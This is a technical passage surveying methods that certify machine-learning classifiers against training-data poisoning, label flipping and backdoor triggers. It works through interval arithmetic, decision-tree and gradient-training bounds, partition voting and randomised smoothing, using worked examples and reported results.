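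The simplest description is an interval, which records only the lowest and highest possible values of a number. Suppose a spammer can insert or delete up to *r* of the toy spam filter's reports. The number of "spam" reports then lies between 30 − *r* and 30 + *r*, and the number of "not spam" reports between 20 − *r* and 20 + *r*. Interval arithmetic subtracts the second interval from the first by pairing opposite extremes, so the margin lies between 10 − 2*r* and 10 + 2*r*. The lower limit is at least zero when *r* is at most 5, so the certificate covers up to five changes.

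The true radius is ten. The two intervals don't reflect the spammer's limit of *r* changes in total, so the calculation allows for *r* deleted "spam" reports and *r* inserted "not spam" reports at the same time. A single interval for the margin would run from 10 − *r* to 10 + *r* and certify all ten changes. Both calculations are sound because their margin intervals contain every possible margin, but the first certifies fewer changes because its margin interval also contains values that no attack can produce.

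### Training a decision tree on many datasets at once

A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. The learning algorithm chooses each question, or split, so that the training examples on each side mostly share a label. Antidote, a tool by Drews and colleagues, can prove that inserted examples have not affected a tree's prediction.

Antidote represents the possible clean datasets as a pair (*T*, *n*), where *T* is the training set the defender has and *n* is the largest number of examples the attacker may have inserted. The pair stands for every dataset made by removing up to *n* examples from *T*.

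For a set *S* of training examples in which class *i* has a share of *p*<sub>i</sub>, the learning algorithm measures how mixed the labels are with the Gini impurity:

G(*S*) = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>).

This is zero if all the labels are the same. A split that divides the examples into *L* and *R* has the score

|*L*| G(*L*) + |*R*| G(*R*),

and the algorithm picks the split with the lowest score. Antidote repeats this process for one test input, using intervals instead of single numbers.

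1. For each possible split, calculate the lowest and highest share each class could have on each side. If *c* of *m* examples belong to a class, removing up to *n* (fewer than *m*) leaves it with a share between max(0, *c* − *n*)/(*m* − *n*) and min(*c*, *m* − *n*)/(*m* − *n*).
2. Use these shares to calculate an interval for the split's score.
3. Find the smallest upper limit among the scores. Keep every split whose lower limit is no higher than this, because any of them might be the best one on the clean data.
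4. For each surviving split, keep only the training examples on the same side as the test input.
5. Repeat until the tree reaches its maximum depth. Certify the prediction if the lowest possible share of one class is above the highest possible share of every other class.

Only the path that the test input follows matters, so Antidote never has to represent a whole tree.

Drews and colleagues illustrate the problem with 13 training points on a number line. Of the nine points with values of 10 or less, seven are white and two are black. The four points above 10 are all black. The split "at most 10" has the lowest score, 3.1, so a tree with one split classifies the value 5 as white. If the attacker inserted up to two of the points, removing them would leave "at most 10" as the best split and at least five sevenths of the points on that side white, so the tree would still classify 5 as white.

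Interval arithmetic can't prove this because its score intervals overlap, running from 0 to 5.1 for "at most 10" and from 1.7 to 11.3 for "at most 3". The analysis therefore has to keep both splits. Under "at most 3", the value 5 falls on a side with four white points and five black ones, which rules out a certificate. The true score ranges don't overlap, because removing two points can't raise the score of "at most 10" above 3.1 or lower that of "at most 3" below 3.75. In a larger dataset, removing two points changes the scores less, so the intervals are narrower and the analysis can discard more splits.

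When several splits survive, the test input may end up with several groups of training examples. Antidote can merge these groups into one pair, but the merged pair covers many extra datasets. In one example from the paper, merging the groups from two surviving splits turns nine training points with at most one removal into the same nine points with up to five removals. Antidote can also keep a separate pair for each surviving split, which gives tighter results but takes more time and memory.

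The difference was large on a version of MNIST 1/7 with black-and-white pixels. For trees with three levels of splits and up to 64 inserted examples, merging certified 15 of 100 test images in an average of 0.7 seconds each. Separate pairs certified 52, but took an average of 32 seconds each and 11 times as much memory. With four levels, the average time rose to 933 seconds.

Greyscale pixels are harder because they allow many more splits. With 13,007 greyscale training images, two levels gave an accuracy of 97.6%. At that depth, Antidote certified 38 of the 100 test images against 64 insertions, about 0.5% of the training set. Each proof took around 800 seconds and covered more than 10<sup>174</sup> possible datasets. The most insertions Drews and colleagues report for one image is 192. But with three levels and separate pairs, every attempt ran past the one-hour limit, even at 0.05% poisoning.

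### Missing records and wrong labels

The pair (*T*, *n*) covers only examples the attacker may have inserted. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extended the method to missing examples, wrong labels and combinations of these with inserted examples. Meyer and colleagues were mainly interested in bias, such as unfair rejections in old hiring records, but a proof that covers every possible wrong label also covers the ones an attacker would choose.

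Most of the procedure stays the same, apart from the limits on each class's share. Suppose *c* of *m* examples belong to a class. If up to *l* labels are wrong, its correct share lies between

(*c* − min(*l*, *c*))/*m* and (*c* + min(*l*, *m* − *c*))/*m*.

If up to *k* examples are missing, the share lies between *c*/(*m* + *k*) and (*c* + *k*)/(*m* + *k*). The missing examples could have any features, so there may be infinitely many possible datasets, but these two limits cover them all.

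The defender can also restrict the changes to one group. In a small hiring example, an employer accepted four of the five applicants with a test score above 3, and the one rejected applicant was Black. If at most one rejection of a Black applicant was unjust, the correct acceptance rate in this branch of the tree is between 80% and 100%, so the tree still recommends hiring a new applicant with a score of 7.

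Meyer and colleagues tested the method on survey data about drug use, census data about income, and COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The table gives the percentage of test inputs with a certificate, whether or not the prediction was correct.

| Dataset | Training examples | Tree accuracy | Type of change | 0.1% of training set | 0.2% | 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
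| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 76% | Missing examples | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 76% | Wrong labels | 94.5% | 94.5% | 92.1% |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 64% | Missing examples | 81.9% | 52.9% | 45.3% |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 64% | Wrong labels | 71.5% | 47.8% | 20.6% |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 83% | Missing examples | 86.9% | 72.8% | 60.9% |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 83% | Wrong labels | 72.9% | 70.2% | 34.8% |

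The datasets differ in size, so 0.4% is about 5 examples in the drug survey, 18 in COMPAS and 130 in the income data. COMPAS has low rates partly because even its best split separates the classes poorly, so a few changes can matter. The trees were small, with one level of splits for the first two datasets and two for the third.

On COMPAS with 0.4% wrong labels, the method certified predictions for 50.4% of White women but for no Black people. A loose proof could cause such a gap, so Meyer and colleagues changed the training data at random and retrained the trees. They found more changed predictions among Black people than among White people, so at least part of the gap comes from the data.

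### An interval around every parameter

Neural networks learn by adjusting numerical parameters through many small updates, so they need a different description. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) proposed Abstract Gradient Training in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. The method keeps an interval around every parameter throughout training. Each interval starts as a single value, because the attacker can't change the initial parameters. Each update then widens the intervals enough to include every value that poisoned data could produce.

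Suppose an update uses a batch of *b* examples, and the attacker may have altered up to *n* of them by a limited amount. For each parameter, let θ<sub>L</sub> and θ<sub>U</sub> be the current lower and upper bounds.

1. For each example *i*, calculate the highest gradient *u*<sub>i</sub> it could have if it is clean, given that every parameter could be anywhere in its interval. This accounts for poison in earlier batches.
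2. Calculate the highest gradient *v*<sub>i</sub> the example could have if the attacker has altered it as well.
3. Assume the attacker chose the *n* examples with the largest increases *v*<sub>i</sub> − *u*<sub>i</sub>. The highest possible average gradient is then

   *U* = (1/*b*) [ Σ *u*<sub>i</sub> + (sum of the *n* largest values of *v*<sub>i</sub> − *u*<sub>i</sub>) ].

4. Calculate the lowest possible average gradient, *L*, in the same way.
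5. With a step size of η, replace θ<sub>L</sub> with θ<sub>L</sub> − η*U* and θ<sub>U</sub> with θ<sub>U</sub> − η*L*.

If the attacker can add or remove any examples, there is no limit on how large a gradient could be. Training must then clip the gradients so that no component is larger than some number κ. In the worst case, the attacker removes the *n* examples with the lowest gradients and adds *n* with gradients of κ, which gives

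*U* = (1/*b*) [ (sum of the *b* − *n* largest values of *u*<sub>i</sub>) + *n*κ ].

Unlike DP-SGD, this method doesn't need noise during training. The limit *n* applies to each batch, so a certificate for *n* = 5 allows five poisoned examples in every batch. It also covers an attacker who alters five examples in the whole dataset, provided the starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed.

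After training, the same interval calculations give the lowest and highest score of each class on a test input. If one class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, the prediction is certified. For a backdoor attack, the calculation also lets the test input vary within a set limit.

### One parameter by hand

In a simple example, a model has a single parameter θ and predicts θ for every input. Its loss on an example with label *y* is ½(θ − *y*)², so the gradient is θ − *y*. There are four training examples, with labels 2, 2, 4 and 4, and each update uses all of them. Training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of ½, and the attacker can change one label by up to 1.

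In the first update, the clean gradients are −2, −2, −4 and −4, which add up to −12. One changed label can move this sum by up to 1 in either direction, so the average gradient lies between −3.25 and −2.75. Subtracting half of this average from zero puts θ between 1.375 and 1.625, compared with 1.5 without poisoning.

In the second update, θ is already uncertain. The clean gradient lies between −0.625 and −0.375 for each label of 2, and between −2.625 and −2.375 for each label of 4. The four gradients add up to between −6.5 and −5.5, or between −7.5 and −4.5 with one changed label. The average therefore lies between −1.875 and −1.125, and the new limits are

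θ<sub>L</sub> = 1.375 + ½ × 1.125 = 1.9375

θ<sub>U</sub> = 1.625 + ½ × 1.875 = 2.5625.

This interval is wider than it needs to be. If *m* is the average label, the update replaces θ with θ − ½(θ − *m*), which equals ½θ + ½*m*. The attacker can only move *m* between 2.75 and 3.25, so the new θ must lie between 2.0625 and 2.4375.

The difference arises because θ appears twice in the update, once as the old value and once in the gradient. Interval arithmetic treats these as two separate numbers. To get the lower limit, it combines the smallest old value of θ with a gradient that occurs only at the largest old value.

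The extra width then enters the next update and grows.

| Updates | Width of the computed interval | Width of the true range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 28.33 | 0.50 |

In this example, each update halves the difference between two models trained on the same data, and the changed label adds 0.25 to the range, so the true range settles at a width of 0.5. The computed interval instead grows by half in each update, plus the same 0.25. After ten updates, it is more than 50 times as wide as the true range.

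### What the intervals can certify

In real networks, the bounds widen for two further reasons. The steps above choose the *n* worst examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to poison the same examples for all of them. Errors also build up from layer to layer. Sosnin and colleagues reduce this problem with an extended version of CROWN, an existing method that bounds a network's outputs with linear functions instead of intervals alone. CROWN was usually tighter for deeper networks, but plain intervals were sometimes tighter for shallow, wide ones, so the team calculates both and keeps the tighter limit for each value.

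On a regression task with household electricity data, the guarantees weakened as the network grew wider or deeper. Larger step sizes made the model learn faster but also widened the intervals faster. Larger batches strengthened the guarantees because the same *n* poisoned examples had less effect on the average gradient. Sosnin and colleagues often had to train with larger batches or for less time than usual to obtain useful guarantees.

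The type of attack also affects how tight the bounds are. In a small two-class problem, allowing five flipped labels produced about as much uncertainty as allowing small feature changes to 200 examples. A flipped label is a larger change because it switches an example to the other class. Guarantees are weaker for problems with more than two classes than for two-class or regression problems, because the interval bounds on the usual multi-class loss function are especially loose.

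The best results came from fine-tuning, which trains only part of an existing network. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues took a network that had learned to tell normal retinal scans from two kinds of abnormality, and trained its final layers to recognise drusen, which are deposits under the retina. They used batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch showed drusen, and the attacker could mislabel some of these. The guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original network at about 600 mislabelled scans per batch. With fewer, the certificate guarantees that fine-tuning still improved accuracy.

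The same network was much weaker against backdoors. Changes of 0.009 to each pixel of the test image brought the certified accuracy below 50% even with clean training data, and poisoned training data can only lower it further.

Sosnin and colleagues compared Abstract Gradient Training with published results for randomised smoothing and Deep Partition Aggregation, using label flipping on the full MNIST dataset. Abstract Gradient Training certified more than smoothing only for small numbers of flips, and never more than Deep Partition Aggregation. However, it analyses one ordinary network, whereas Deep Partition Aggregation required 3,000 models in this comparison.

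Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their method with partitioning in future work. A later paper, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), covers poisoning, differential privacy and unlearning in one framework. Unlearning removes the influence of deleted data from a trained model.

### FullCert and MIBP-Cert

*FullCert* (2024) appeared in the same month as the paper by Sosnin, Müller and colleagues and has a similar aim. It computes sound limits on the combined effect of changes to the training data and the test input, and comes with an open-source library called BoundFlow. *FullCert* claims to be the first certifier to cover both kinds of attack together with certainty, but Abstract Gradient Training also covers both in its backdoor certificates, so the two papers share this advance.

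MIBP-Cert, by Lorenz and colleagues, replaces much of the interval arithmetic with optimisation. According to Sosnin and colleagues, it formulates each training update as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver then finds bounds on the parameters after that update.

In the one-parameter example, a solver that treats θ as the same number in both places finds the true range after the second update, 2.0625 to 2.4375. With several parameters, some extra width remains if each update passes on only a separate interval for each parameter. For instance, poisoning might always raise two parameters together, but separate intervals also allow one to rise while the other falls. MIBP-Cert is therefore still incomplete, although it avoids some of the errors within an update.

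### Solving the whole training run exactly

In 2026, Sosnin and colleagues removed these errors by putting the attack, every training update and the final test into a single mixed-integer programme. Its unknowns include the poisoned data, the parameters after each update and a number *s*<sub>i</sub> for each training example, which is 1 if the attacker alters that example and 0 otherwise. The attacker's limits become

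Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *n* and *x*<sub>i</sub> − ε*s*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *x̃*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>i</sub> + ε*s*<sub>i</sub>,

where *x̃*<sub>i</sub> is the altered version of the features *x*<sub>i</sub>. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is 0, both sides of the second condition equal *x*<sub>i</sub>, so the features can't change. Further equations link the parameters after each update to those before it, exactly as in training. The solver then looks for the attack that causes the most test errors.

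During the search, the solver tracks the damage done by the worst attack it has found and an upper bound on the damage any attack can do. When the two are equal, no attack can do more damage than the one found, so the certificate is both sound and complete. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate, but it may overstate the damage an attack can do.

This method requires so much computation that it is restricted to very small problems. All the experiments used models with a single linear layer, and each run had a one-hour time limit.

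| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Test examples | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | Two classes | 80 | 20 | 8 arbitrary replacements |
| Diabetes progression | Regression | 320 | 89 | 50 labels changed by up to 0.5 |
| Halfmoons (artificial) | Two classes | 100 | 40 | Various numbers of label flips |

On Halfmoons, the solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only for up to five flips. There are about 79 million ways to flip up to five of 100 labels, so a large computer could try them all on such a small model. The diabetes result is more impressive because trying every possibility is impossible. There are about 10<sup>59</sup> ways to choose 50 of the 320 examples, and each label can take any value within its limits. In the worst attack, the training loss kept rising and falling instead of settling.

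Sosnin and colleagues also tried the earlier incomplete methods on these problems and got a certified accuracy of 0%. They attribute this to the small size of the datasets, which gives each poisoned example a large effect. The result therefore doesn't show how the methods compare on larger datasets, where the exact programme is too slow to use.

### Replacing the network with a kernel

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues avoid following the updates by using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For an infinitely wide network trained in small steps, this kernel stays the same throughout training. The trained network then gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier found by solving a single optimisation problem. Their certificates only have to account for how poisoned data could change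 the solution to that problem, however many updates training would take.

Label flipping is the easiest case because it leaves the kernel unchanged. The kernel depends only on the features and the design of the network, much as the weights in randomised smoothing for linear regression don't depend on the labels. Sosnin and colleagues describe the kernel-based certificates for label poisoning as sound and complete for the infinitely wide network. If the attacker alters features, the kernel changes, and the certificate has to bound those changes too.

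Rose and Oprea report that this line of work covers support vector machines and graph neural networks, and includes certificates against poisoning, backdoors and label flipping. A graph neural network classifies linked items, such as research papers connected by citations. It uses the features of an item's neighbours as well as the item's own, so a poisoned item can affect predictions for the items around it.

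The proof applies to the infinitely wide network. Real networks have finite width, so their kernel changes during training and their predictions differ somewhat from the support vector machine's. To extend the proof to a real network, the defender would also have to prove that this difference is too small to change the prediction.

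## Which attacks does each family cover?

In 2023, Liu and colleagues summarised in a table what existing certificates cover. Bagging, partition voting and their own method based on differential privacy covered modified, inserted and deleted examples. Randomised smoothing covered only modified examples. Earlier work on differential privacy covered all three, but only on average, not for single predictions.

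The smoothing entry combined two methods, one that covers only changed labels and another that covers only changed features. The entry for Liu and colleagues' own method relied on the group-privacy theorem that Saxena and colleagues later found wrong, though their replacement proof restores the coverage. The summary also left out abstract interpretation and had no column for triggers in the test input. An updated version follows.

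| Family | Insertion and deletion | Arbitrary replacement | Label flipping | Bounded feature changes | Trigger in the test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes, as replacements | Yes, as replacements; added feature noise can give more | Only with noise on the test input |
| Randomised smoothing | Bagging only | Bagging only | Bagging or label noise | Bagging or feature noise | Only with noise on the test input |
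| Majority vote | Yes | Yes | Yes; one variant counts each flip once | Yes, as replacements | Only with test noise or a separate proof for each base model |
| Run-off election | Yes | Yes | Yes, as replacements | Yes, as replacements | Only in a variant that splits the features |
| Abstract interpretation | Some tools | Some tools | Most tools | Some tools | Some tools |

"As replacements" means that the certificate covers the attack but gives no stronger guarantee, even though the attacker is restricted. For example, a certificate against 22 arbitrary replacements also covers 22 barely altered images, but it doesn't cover a 23rd, however small the alteration.

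### Where the variants differ

Among the smoothing methods, only subsampling handles insertion and deletion. Noise on labels or features doesn't change the number of examples, so a noisy set of 51 reports can always be distinguished from a noisy set of 50. The total variation distance between their distributions is therefore 1, and no vote is large enough for a certificate. Subsampling works because most subsamples don't contain the extra example. The framework of Rose and Oprea combines subsampling with noise, but its guarantee covers only changes to existing examples, so it doesn't apply to a spammer who opens new accounts.

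Certificates against bounded feature changes limit either the number of altered examples or the size of the alterations. *RAB* (2020), by Weber and colleagues, limits the size. It trains each classifier on a copy of the whole training set with fresh Gaussian noise added to the features, and limits the total length of the attacker's change, which is the square root of the sum of all squared feature changes. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1. Within the same limit, the attacker could instead move 100 images by 0.1 each, or 10,000 images by 0.01 each.

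With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 and a vote of 90% to 10%, a randomised smoothing certificate holds as long as the combined change to the training set has an L2 norm below 1.28. This covers an attacker who moves all 60,000 MNIST training images by 0.005 each, which no certificate based on counting changed examples could cover. If the attacker moves each changed image by 1, however, the certificate covers only one such image, and it doesn't cover replacing even a single image with a completely different one.

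Differential privacy can also use a limit on feature changes if the defender adds Gaussian noise to the training images before running DP-SGD. Saxena and colleagues prove that the added noise multiplies the privacy profile by the total variation distance between two Gaussians whose means are *r* apart, which is always less than 1. Their theorem describes *K* altered examples with "bounded norm *r*", and the proof works if *r* limits the combined change to all *K*. If each example can move by *r*, the combined change can reach *r*√*K*, and the formula has to use that distance instead. For four images that each move by one standard deviation of the noise, the correct factor is 0.68 rather than 0.38. The experiments appear to limit each image separately, so those results need checking.

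Abstract interpretation tools differ in which attacks they cover. Antidote covers only inserted examples, and its extension by Meyer and colleagues also covers missing examples and wrong labels. Abstract Gradient Training covers altered labels, bounded feature changes and triggers, as well as added and removed examples if training clips the gradients. The exact mixed-integer method covers arbitrary replacements, but only on very small problems. The kernel-based certificates cover altered features, flipped labels and backdoors for infinitely wide networks.

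### Why a trigger needs its own proof

A pointwise certificate applies to only one input *x*. A backdoor attacker submits *x* with a trigger added, which is a different input with its own radius.

Suppose the toy spam filter judges each message by the user reports on its rarest word. A message whose rarest word is "prize" has 30 reports of "spam" against 20 of "not spam", so its certified radius is ten. The spammer then adds the string "zqx7", which has no reports yet. The tie rule still sends the message to the spam folder, but a single fake "not spam" report about "zqx7" would let it through. The message with the trigger therefore has a radius of zero, even though the original message's certificate is valid.

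The defender can calculate a certificate for the triggered message when it arrives, but the certificate doesn't help if the trigger also fools a model trained on clean data.

A joint certificate compares the prediction on the clean input after clean training with the prediction on the triggered input after poisoned training. It guarantees that

*f*<sub>D′</sub>(*x′*) = *f*<sub>D</sub>(*x*)

for every permitted poisoned dataset *D′* and every *x′* within a set distance of *x*. This also covers an attacker who leaves the training data alone and changes only the test input. A joint certificate can therefore never be stronger than the model's resistance to small changes in its input, however clean the training data is.

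### Adding noise to everything

Smoothing extends naturally to joint attacks on the training set and the test input, because its proof treats training and prediction as a single function and the defender can randomise both inputs together. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) randomly changes the training features, the training labels and the test input. Its certificate sets one limit on the total number of changed entries across all three. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and one label, so replacing a single training image and its label can use up 785 changes.

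Weber and colleagues call *RAB* the first result on certified robustness against backdoor attacks, although another paper on the subject had appeared a month earlier. The two papers give different guarantees. According to Saxena and colleagues, RAB's definition of backdoor robustness does not cover joint changes to the training data and the test input.

BagFlip, a 2022 method by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, adds subsampling. As Rose and Oprea describe it, the defender draws *k* training examples at random and then, with some probability, replaces each feature and each label with a random value. The defender randomises the test input in the same way. The certificate covers attackers who alter up to a set number of training examples, a set number of features in each one, and a set number of features in the test input.

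Suppose an attacker draws a patch of nine pixels on some training images, changes their labels, and draws the same patch on the test image. If a subsample contains *c* of the altered images, the clean and poisoned versions differ in 10*c* + 9 entries, so with two altered images the noise must mask 29 entries. Most subsamples contain few altered images or none, so the noise usually has to mask far fewer entries than it would if every model trained on the whole set.

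BagFlip treats the label as one more feature, so features and labels must have the same number of possible values and the same noise. It can therefore certify against changed labels for black-and-white images with two classes, but not with ten. Rose and Oprea also point out that BagFlip's proof allows the learner to know which examples the defender drew. Real learners don't use this information, so they may be more robust than the certificate shows.

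### Combining a partition vote with test noise

A partition vote already protects the training data, so a joint certificate only has to add protection for the test input. Saxena and colleagues proved how the two protections combine. They treat the vote as a random draw in which the defender picks one of *N* shards, takes the model trained on it, and adds noise to the test input. If the attacker can change *R* shards, the privacy profile of the whole procedure is

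δ(ε) = *R*/*N* + (1 − *R*/*N*) δ<sub>b</sub>(ε),

where δ<sub>b</sub> is the profile of the test noise alone. The draw picks a poisoned shard with probability *R*/*N*, and the theorem then allows the attacker any effect at all. In the remaining cases the model is clean and only the trigger matters.

The earlier condition on privacy profiles turns this into a certificate:

max<sub>ε</sub> e<sup>−ε</sup>(*p*<sub>1</sub> − δ(ε)) + max<sub>ε</sub> e<sup>−ε</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub> − δ(ε)) > 1.

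Without a trigger or test noise, this reduces to the ordinary vote condition.

1. The test input is the same in both cases, so δ<sub>b</sub>(0) = 0 and δ(0) = *R*/*N*.
2. Both maxima occur at ε = 0. For positive ε, δ stays at *R*/*N* while the factor e<sup>−ε</sup> shrinks. For negative ε, the first term becomes (1 − *R*/*N*) − e<sup>−ε</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>), which is smaller than its value at zero, and the second term behaves in the same way.
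3. The condition is therefore (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *R*/*N*) + (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub> − *R*/*N*) > 1, or

*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> > 2*R*/*N*.

With 250 shards and a vote of 150 to 60, the gap is 0.36, so *R* can be at most 44. Counting votes gives the same radius when ties go to the runner-up.

The theorem counts replacing an example as one change, but a replacement can change two shards when hashing assigns examples to shards, as Rose and Oprea note. It is safer to read *R* as the number of changed shards, so *R* = 44 covers 44 insertions or deletions but only 22 replacements.

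Suppose there are 100 shards and two classes, Gaussian noise is added to the test input, and the vote on the noisy copies averages 90% to 10%. The theorem then gives these limits.

| Length of the trigger, in standard deviations of the noise | Changed shards covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 1.28 or more | None |

Adding more noise to the test image covers a longer trigger but makes the image harder to recognise. Saxena and colleagues reduce this problem by training the shard models on images with the same amount of noise. They also combine test noise with DP-SGD by adding the test noise's privacy loss to the losses from the training steps.

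PECAN, a 2023 defence by the BagFlip team, gives a deterministic certificate against backdoors. It uses a partition vote, and the defender tries to prove, for each base model separately, that no trigger of the permitted size changes that model's vote. Suppose the proof succeeds for 130, 50 and 30 of the models in the earlier vote of 150 to 60 to 40. In the worst case, the trigger moves all 30 unproven votes for the winner and the smaller classes to the runner-up, making the result 130 to 90. Poisoning one shard can then narrow the gap by two, so the joint radius is 20 if ties go to the winner, compared with 45 without a trigger.

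A defence can also split the features. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's version, each base model uses only a few pixels of every image. If no two models share a pixel, an attacker who changes one pixel position affects only one vote, even after changing it in every training image and in the test image. The certificate therefore counts changed pixel positions instead of changed examples. In this basic form it doesn't cover flipped labels, because every model is trained on all the labels.

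### Four separate limits

Rose and Oprea set separate limits on the number of altered training examples, the feature change and label change in each one, and the change to the test input. The defence draws a subsample and adds noise to its features and labels and to the test input. The defender can leave out any of these steps, so plain bagging, BagFlip and randomly flipped labels are all special cases of this defence.

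The proof is the hard part, because *n* training examples give *n*<sup>k</sup> possible subsamples of size *k*, each with its own noise distribution. The Neyman-Pearson lemma requires ranking the outcomes of this whole mixture, which quickly becomes impractical.

Rose and Oprea use f-divergences instead. An f-divergence measures the difference between a clean distribution *P* and a poisoned distribution *Q* by averaging a function of their ratio:

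*D*<sub>f</sub>(*Q* ‖ *P*) = average over *P* of *f*(*Q*/*P*),

where *f* is convex and *f*(1) = 0. Choosing *f*(*u*) = ½|*u* − 1| gives the total variation distance. Another family of functions gives the hockey-stick divergences, which make up the privacy profile. If no permitted attack creates a divergence above some limit τ, the vote shares can't move further than τ either. A small optimisation problem then looks for the poisoned vote shares within this limit that are worst for the leading class. If the leader stays ahead even there, the prediction is certified.

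We still need to find τ. Suppose the attacker changes *m* training images, each by a distance of at most ε<sub>f</sub>, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

1. Draw the same *k* positions from the clean and the poisoned dataset, and let *s* be the number of draws that pick an altered image.
2. The two noisy subsamples then follow Gaussian distributions whose centres are at most ε<sub>f</sub>√*s* apart. The total variation distance between them is at most 2Φ(ε<sub>f</sub>√*s*/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.
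3. Each draw picks an altered image with probability *m*/*n*, so *s* follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over *s* gives

τ = Σ<sub>s</sub> Binom(*s*; *k*, *m*/*n*) · [2Φ(ε<sub>f</sub>√*s*/(2σ)) − 1].

Grouping the subsamples by *s* reduces *n*<sup>k</sup> cases to *k* + 1 terms. If the attacker can change the images without limit, the bracket is 1 for every *s* above zero, and τ becomes 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)<sup>k</sup>, as in bagging.

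The table uses the MNIST settings of Rose and Oprea, with 60,000 images, subsamples of 100 and σ = 0.5. It shows the vote gap, 2τ, that this bound requires to certify 100 altered images.

| Limit on the change to each image (ε<sub>f</sub>) | Vote gap needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.1 percentage points |
| 1 | 21.4 percentage points |
| 2 | 29.4 percentage points |
| No limit | 30.7 percentage points |

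A length of 2 corresponds to turning four black pixels white, and a limit that loose has almost no value. Likewise, in the MNIST experiments, certified radii were much larger than for plain bagging when ε<sub>f</sub> was 1, but almost the same when ε<sub>f</sub> was 2. Plain bagging is therefore the better choice against an attacker who can draw even a small visible patch.

Allowing a trigger of length up to ε<sub>te</sub> changes ε<sub>f</sub>√*s* in the formula to √(ε<sub>f</sub>²*s* + ε<sub>te</sub>²). This makes the *s* = 0 term nonzero, because the trigger can affect even a model trained on an entirely clean subsample. With σ = 1 and ε<sub>f</sub> = 1, certifying 100 altered images requires a gap of 12.1 points without a trigger and 81 points with a trigger of length 1. Using the hockey-stick divergences instead of total variation, as the experiments do, lowers this requirement, but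 the trigger still takes up most of the margin.

### The comparison with RAB

Rose and Oprea compared their method with RAB on MNIST 1/7. The attacker could move each altered training image by a distance of 1, and the test image by the same amount, but could not change any labels. RAB's certified accuracy became trivial once more than 0.5% of the training data was poisoned. Their method had a certified accuracy above 45% with 2% poisoned, which is about 260 of the 13,007 training images.

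Subsampling explains most of this difference. RAB trains every model on all the poisoned images, so 260 images and a trigger create a change of length √261, or about 16. Hiding this change would take noise many times larger than the full range from black to white. A subsample of 100 images contains about two poisoned images on average, so with the trigger the change has a length of about √3, or 1.7.

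A clearer vote doesn't make up for this in RAB. If all 10,000 models agree, the statistical limits used in these experiments put the leading class's probability at about 99.8%. With σ = 1, that certifies a total length of just under 3, enough for the trigger and about seven poisoned images, whereas a poisoning rate of 0.5% means 65 images.

The comparison uses an attacker that RAB wasn't designed for. Rose and Oprea converted RAB's limit on the total change into limits on individual images, and extended it to include the trigger. Against RAB's own attacker, who can spread a change over the whole training set, their framework gives the same certificate as RAB.

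In tests of other ways to measure and hide feature changes, Gaussian noise was usually the best choice. Uniform noise was competitive with it only when the limit applied to the sum of all pixel changes in an image and the attacker altered less than about 1.2% of the images. Laplace noise was slightly better for the same kind of limit at poisoning rates of 1.5% and above. BagFlip does not benefit from this kind of limit because it counts changed pixels, and an attacker can change every pixel slightly while keeping the total small.

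When the attacker could change both labels and features, adding strong noise to both extended the certificates on MNIST 1/7 to cover changes to 3.5% of the training set, or about 455 images. Again, only problems with two classes benefited.

### Attackers who adapt during training

Most of these certificates assume that the attacker changes the dataset once, before training starts. But a spam filter may keep learning from new reports, so a spammer can choose each fake report based on how the filter responded to earlier ones. Whether a certificate still holds against such an attacker depends on its proof.

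The partition vote's certificate still holds against an attacker who watches the training, provided the total number of changes stays within the radius. The proof already assumes that a poisoned shard produces the worst possible model, and clean shards never receive the attacker's examples, so watching can't help the attacker do more damage than the proof allows for.

Abstract Gradient Training's guarantee also holds whatever the attacker has seen, because at each update its intervals include every parameter value that any permitted poisoning could produce. The limit of *n* poisoned examples applies to each batch, so the attacker can choose new ones for each batch.

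The usual privacy accounting for DP-SGD already allows for an observer who sees the model after every step. The privacy limit for each step holds whatever happened in earlier steps, so the certificate still holds if the attacker rewrites their examples after seeing the current model. This requires that the attacker can't see the next batch or its noise in advance. If the defender checks each split of additions and removals separately, the split must also stay the same throughout training. A tighter analysis that covers only the finished model may not give this protection.

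Bagging is more fragile, because its proof requires the attacker to choose the changes without knowing the random draws. Suppose the defender trains 1,000 models on subsamples of 100 from the 60,000 MNIST images. An attacker who replaces 100 images without seeing the draws alters the training data of about 15% of the models. An attacker who sees the draws can replace the 100 images that appear in the most subsamples and alter about half of the models' training data, far more than the certificate allows for. Label noise and feature noise have the same weakness. The defender can avoid it by fixing the dataset before making any random draws, and by drawing again and retraining whenever new data arrives.

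## Is the guarantee deterministic or probabilistic?

A certificate can be probabilistic in three different senses, and a method may be probabilistic in one of them and not in another.

The learner may be random. Training a differentially private model twice on the same data gives two different models, which may disagree about the same email. A certificate for a single input then covers the prediction the learner makes most often.

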